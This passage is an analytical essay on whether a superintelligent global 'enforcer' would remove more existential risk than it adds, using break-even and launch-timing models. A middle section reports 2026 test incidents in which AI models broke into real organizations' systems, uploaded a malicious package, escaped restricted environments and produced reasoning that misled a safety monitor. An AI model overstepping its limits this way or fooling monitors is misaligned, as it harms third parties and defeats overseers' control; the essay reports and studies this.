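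Less experimentation would have some benefit in a vulnerable world. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* describes a common belief that political liberty is good partly because it produces technological progress. If the next invention could be a black ball, that progress is also dangerous. But surveillance that deters dangerous experiments could also deter a biologist from studying a pathogen to make a vaccine, or a dissenter from arguing that the enforcer is no longer necessary.

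### When liberty is no longer useful

Anders Sandberg is concerned with what happens to human autonomy when society no longer needs it. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a talk on the theme of his recent book with the legal scholar Cyril Holm on law, liberty and existential risk, he explains that institutions from queues to markets help people with limited minds to coordinate. These institutions currently rely on the decisions of autonomous individuals. If AI could coordinate everything better, producing material welfare would no longer require human autonomy. Sandberg asks whether humanity could enjoy the benefits of such coordination and still keep a "liveable niche".

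*Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, Stockholm University's description of a research project that Sandberg manages, applies this to law. A free market uses individual liberty as a kind of computing method, in which each person works out what is best for them and the results add up to efficient production. Equality before the law, the duty to keep promises and the bans on killing and stealing protect that process. If a machine could produce more without that process, a utilitarian who valued these principles only for their economic results would have no reason to keep them. The project aims to understand and perhaps resist that "seemingly unattractive conclusion".

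An enforcer that only prevented mass destruction would leave markets alone, so this problem is most serious for broader designs such as Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would also help to abolish scarcity. But people who trusted a superintelligence with their survival might well ask it to run the economy too. Any defence of liberty based on prosperity would then fail, though Pettit's would still hold, because he objects to having a master even when the master makes people richer.

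## Would the enforcer remove more risk than it adds?

People might accept rule by a superintelligent enforcer in exchange for survival, but only if it makes survival more likely. According to premise 6, it would, because its dangers are smaller than the dangers it removes. But the enforcer could itself be the invention that ruins the world, and nobody has measured either set of dangers.

### Superintelligence as a black ball

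In an endnote, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world example of a Type-2a vulnerability. Such a race could end in disaster even if no competitor wants one, as long as each believes that the others will launch anyway.

Superintelligence could fit two of his other categories. If careful, well-coordinated people launched a machine with a flaw they had all missed, the result would be a Type-0 accident. If many people had access to an obedient superintelligence, some might use it to design the cheap weapons that create a Type-1 vulnerability, as Nielsen fears.

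The enforcer's builders would be competing in this race too, and they would have an unusually good reason to hurry. In another endnote, Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse". When many actors can each take a step alone, an unwise step becomes likely even if they all share the same goals, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Suppose five well-meaning projects can each launch an enforcer that is not yet safe, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one launches is about 67 per cent.

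### A break-even rule

Let *D* be the chance of devastation over the next century without an enforcer. With one, a chance *q* remains, because the machine would miss some attacks and couldn't prevent every kind of disaster. Building it also has a one-off chance *s* of causing catastrophe or permanent tyranny, because its goals could be wrong or somebody could capture it.

The total risk with the enforcer is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. On risk alone, building it is favoured only if this is less than *D*, which means that

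*s* < (*D* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If *D* is 20 per cent and *q* is 2 per cent, the limit is about 18 per cent. If better defences and human policing first cut *D* to 8 per cent, the limit falls to about 6 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones, but they show that milder measures could considerably weaken the case for the enforcer.

The rule treats the two kinds of disaster as equally bad, which biases it in the enforcer's favour. Civilization could recover from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but not from a superintelligence that killed everyone or a tyranny that really was permanent. If a failed enforcer is *k* times as bad as devastation, the limit becomes (*D* − *q*) / (*k* − *q*). The table keeps *q* at 2 per cent.

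| Chance of devastation without the enforcer | Limit on *s* if failure is equally bad | If five times as bad | If ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 49 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 18 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 6 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The rule also leaves out the freedom people would lose under an enforcer that worked, and any benefits the enforcer might bring besides safety. Those benefits could be enormous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent medicine would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.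 Launching at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Almost all of this gain comes from medicine, so it does little to support an enforcer. A machine that only prevented mass murder would add few years to the average life. Goertzel's AI Nanny could bring the medical benefits, since its mandate includes helping to abolish involuntary death, but so could a superintelligent researcher with no authority over anyone. Less general AI might provide many of them too. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of the calculation. In a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the question of which timing minimizes existential risk for later work that "might never get done".

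### When waiting is safer

Even if an enforcer would remove more risk than it adds, building it this year could still be a mistake. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) distinguishes "state risk", which people face for as long as they remain in a dangerous situation, from "transition risk", which they face once, when they leave it. Waiting prolongs the state risk but gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk.

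Suppose the background risk is a constant *λ* per year, the launch risk shrinks at a rate *κ* per year, and a successful launch ends the danger. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *λ* / (*λ* + *κ*). If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 1 per cent.

A 20 per cent chance of devastation per century is about 0.22 per cent a year. At the same rate of safety progress, people should therefore wait until the launch risk falls to about 2 per cent, even though the break-even rule would accept 18 per cent. If the launch risk is 18 per cent now, that would take 21 years. The background risk over those years is nearly 5 per cent, so the total risk from waiting would be less than 7 per cent, compared with 18 per cent from launching at once.

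This advantage disappears if safety research makes no progress or if the background danger is much higher. If that danger is 2 per cent a year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 17 per cent. Similarly, in Bostrom's models, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. For many of his settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. An enforcer's builders could follow this plan by testing the machine before giving it sensors, robots or authority, but a race would pressure them to cut the pause short.

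Binder adds that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. By the same formula, a government that puts its own chance of being destroyed at 1 per cent a year would accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent. Publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger. If the technique cut the launch risk from 15 to 8 per cent, that government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

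### Is a limited guardian easier to make safe?

Goertzel thinks an AI Nanny would be easier to create than a good Singularity, mainly because it wouldn't radically redesign itself. An AI that keeps rewriting its own mind has to preserve its goals through every rewrite, which he thinks raises "very thorny" problems. He also thinks that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves an almost irreducible uncertainty. By comparison, he calls the AI Nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large engineering project.

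Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, warned that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. They were less hopeful about an AI Nanny as a shortcut, and thought that making a safe one would require solving most of the problems of making a fully friendly superintelligence.

Giving up rapid self-improvement removes one hard problem, but the machine's makers would still have to specify what it should prevent and what it may do to prevent it. They would also have to make sure it understood those instructions as they meant them, even in situations nobody had foreseen. They couldn't reliably check its reasoning, because it would be far more intelligent than they are. The machine would also have to tell genuine corrections from plotters' attempts to deceive or disable it.

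Some of Goertzel's critics feared that the AI Nanny would change its goals and become a selfish dictator. He replied that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to abandon them. This fairly answers the worry about corruption, but it doesn't address the risk of permanent mistakes.

Other critics cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel considers Omohundro's arguments mainly evolutionary and thinks they apply to an AI competing with rough equals. But an enforcer would have a reason to seek power even without rivals, because more sensors and robots would help it stop more attacks.

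Goertzel admits there is no perfect way to keep the machine from misreading its goals. He would instruct it to stay open to the possibility that it has misread them, but it could misread that instruction too. He recommends getting a feel for it before giving it too much power, and says the real test is whether the machine is better than the alternatives.

An AI Nanny could be easier to make safe than a fully friendly superintelligence and still fail that test. If the superintelligence had a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster and the AI Nanny had a 25 per cent chance, Goertzel's premise would be true, but the AI Nanny would still be above the 18 per cent limit in the example.

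### How current models treat limits

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether AI systems respect the limits people set for them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

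In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers then replayed parts of the episode with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

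Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realized its target was real, but usually continued when researchers replayed that moment.

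Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorized actions. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection wasn't necessary for this kind of behaviour.

Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic urges caution about the absolute rates of harmful actions, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour and the models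 were right when they concluded the situation was simulated.

Mythos 5 found reasons why its limits didn't apply, rather than openly rejecting them. An enforcer forbidden to harm innocent people might similarly find reasons to count someone as guilty. The model's reasoning also misled software meant to catch dangerous behaviour. One monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when it couldn't read that reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could.

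Anthropic chose to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without some exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, because employees found that version much more usable. It now considers omitting those exercises a mistake. An enforcer's builders would be tempted to omit similar training, since a machine that often stopped to question whether it had the authority to act would let more attacks through.

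These failures are much less serious than a machine seizing power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between models. It believes current training methods can probably fix these faults, but says that robustly aligning extremely powerful future models is an unsolved problem.

None of these percentages is an estimate of *s*. A superintelligence might understand its limits far better than Mythos 5 did, but its failures might also be much harder to notice or reverse. The incidents do show that developers can't yet predict how a model will behave in kinds of situations they haven't thought to test. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

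An enforcer would face unfamiliar situations for as long as it ran, and nobody could test it with worldwide authority before launch. To show by trial alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that *s* was below 6 per cent, its builders would need about 49 successful launches in a row. They would have only one launch, so their confidence would have to come from understanding how the machine works.

### If cheap weapons come first

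The enforcer can't protect anyone until its software is running and its sensors and robots are in place around the world, but instructions for making a weapon could spread in a day. Suppose that half of the 20 per cent risk falls before the enforcer is ready. If civilization survives that period, the remaining risk is about 11 per cent, and the break-even limit for switching the enforcer on is about 9 per cent instead of 18.

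The project could also add to the danger before launch. If leaked models or stolen designs created an extra 5 per cent chance of devastation, the original limit would fall from 18 to about 14 per cent.

If cheap weapons arrive long before superintelligence, people will have to rely on defences and human policing to survive. If those fail, there may be nobody left to build the enforcer. If they hold for decades, that will be some evidence that the world can manage without an enforcer, though it might only have been lucky.

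If superintelligence arrives well before cheap weapons of mass destruction, the enforcer's builders have time to test it, and the case for hurrying is weak. The enforcer would be most useful if both arrived at about the same time, but its builders would then have the least time to make it safe. The two could arrive together because the AI that helps to build an enforcer could also help attackers.

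The 2026 evidence doesn't settle which order is most likely. Laboratory skill still seems to be an obstacle for attackers, but AI is improving quickly. Bostrom expects existential risk to increase as other powerful technologies emerge, even if we hold back superintelligence.

### Breakdowns that nobody intends

Civilization could also collapse without anyone attacking it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that white and gray balls could accumulate and cause a collapse even if the urn contains no black ball. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

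In the simplest case, a system fails if any one of its parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With 100 parts that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, that probability is 9.5 per cent. With 1,000 such parts, it is 63 per cent.

Real systems have backups, but the backups may share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Companies also spend too little on resilience, because a company that fails doesn't pay for the damage to everyone else. Manheim thinks moderate spending on resilience could even make a collapse worse, because failures would become rarer and people would build more on top of a weak system before it broke.

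Manheim assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient, that society never becomes rich enough to afford backups easily, and that weaknesses remain hard to find. He accepts that his hypothesis fails if any of these assumptions is wrong. His real examples are temporary disruptions, so they illustrate how a collapse might spread but don't show that one is becoming likely.

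Manheim concludes that preventive policing would not reduce this risk, though global governance and limits on technology might. Such breakdowns therefore count towards both *D* and *q* in the break-even rule. If they raise *q* from 2 to 5 per cent, the limit on *s* is about 16 per cent when *D* is 20 per cent, and about 3 per cent when *D* is 8 per cent.

A superintelligence might be very good at finding hidden weaknesses, but it could report them without any power to enforce its advice. An enforcer with the powers of Goertzel's AI Nanny would itself be a weakness, since a single fault could disrupt policing, factories and transport at once. After a few generations, hardly anyone might know how to manage without it.

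### Would the danger pass by itself?

The break-even rule covers only one century, but an enforcer might last much longer. One prominent claim in this field, according to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), is that humanity is in a once-in-history "time of perils", during which it will either secure stability or perish. Goertzel's plan fits this claim because his AI Nanny would protect people only until they worked out how to manage without it.

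David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that the danger will pass. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century and can expect to survive for another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is four centuries if *r* is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Preventing a catastrophe now gains little if an equally large danger returns next century. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

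People who think the risk is high now usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to justify expecting the risk to fall by much.

He also doubts that greater unity would be enough. Some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would make reducing the risk at most 20 times as important to its government as it already is to theirs. This is a good point about motivation, but it doesn't address Bostrom's main reason for wanting global governance, which is that it could stop arms races that no country can stop alone.

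Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety and so drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that the danger is temporary. But he objects that the argument depends on consumption being the cause of the danger, when technology is the more likely cause, and on societies spending their resources nearly optimally. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it.

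In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity. His paper therefore doesn't refute the case for an enforcer, but his model can be used to examine it. The table assumes that a 2 per cent risk of extinction remains in every century the enforcer runs, because the enforcer might break down or somebody might misuse it. It also assumes that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction.

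| Risk per century without an enforcer | How long the enforcer lasts | Limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent now, 0.1 per cent later | One century | 18 per cent |
| 20 per cent now, 0.1 per cent later | Forever | No launch is worth it |
| 20 per cent forever | One century | 18 per cent |
| 20 per cent forever | Forever | 92 per cent |

If the danger never passes, a permanent enforcer seems worth almost any risk. Binder's model similarly implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, launching even a very dangerous machine is eventually justified. But the 92 per cent figure assumes that the enforcer holds the risk at 2 per cent for dozens of centuries while technology keeps advancing, and that nobody ever finds a safer way to reduce the danger.

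If the danger would have passed by itself, a permanent enforcer is a bad choice even if its launch is certain to succeed. People would face a 2 per cent risk of extinction every century, when without the enforcer the risk would be 0.1 per cent in each century after the first. Its builders would have to decide without knowing whether the danger would pass, and if they were wrong, the enforcer might be impossible to switch off.
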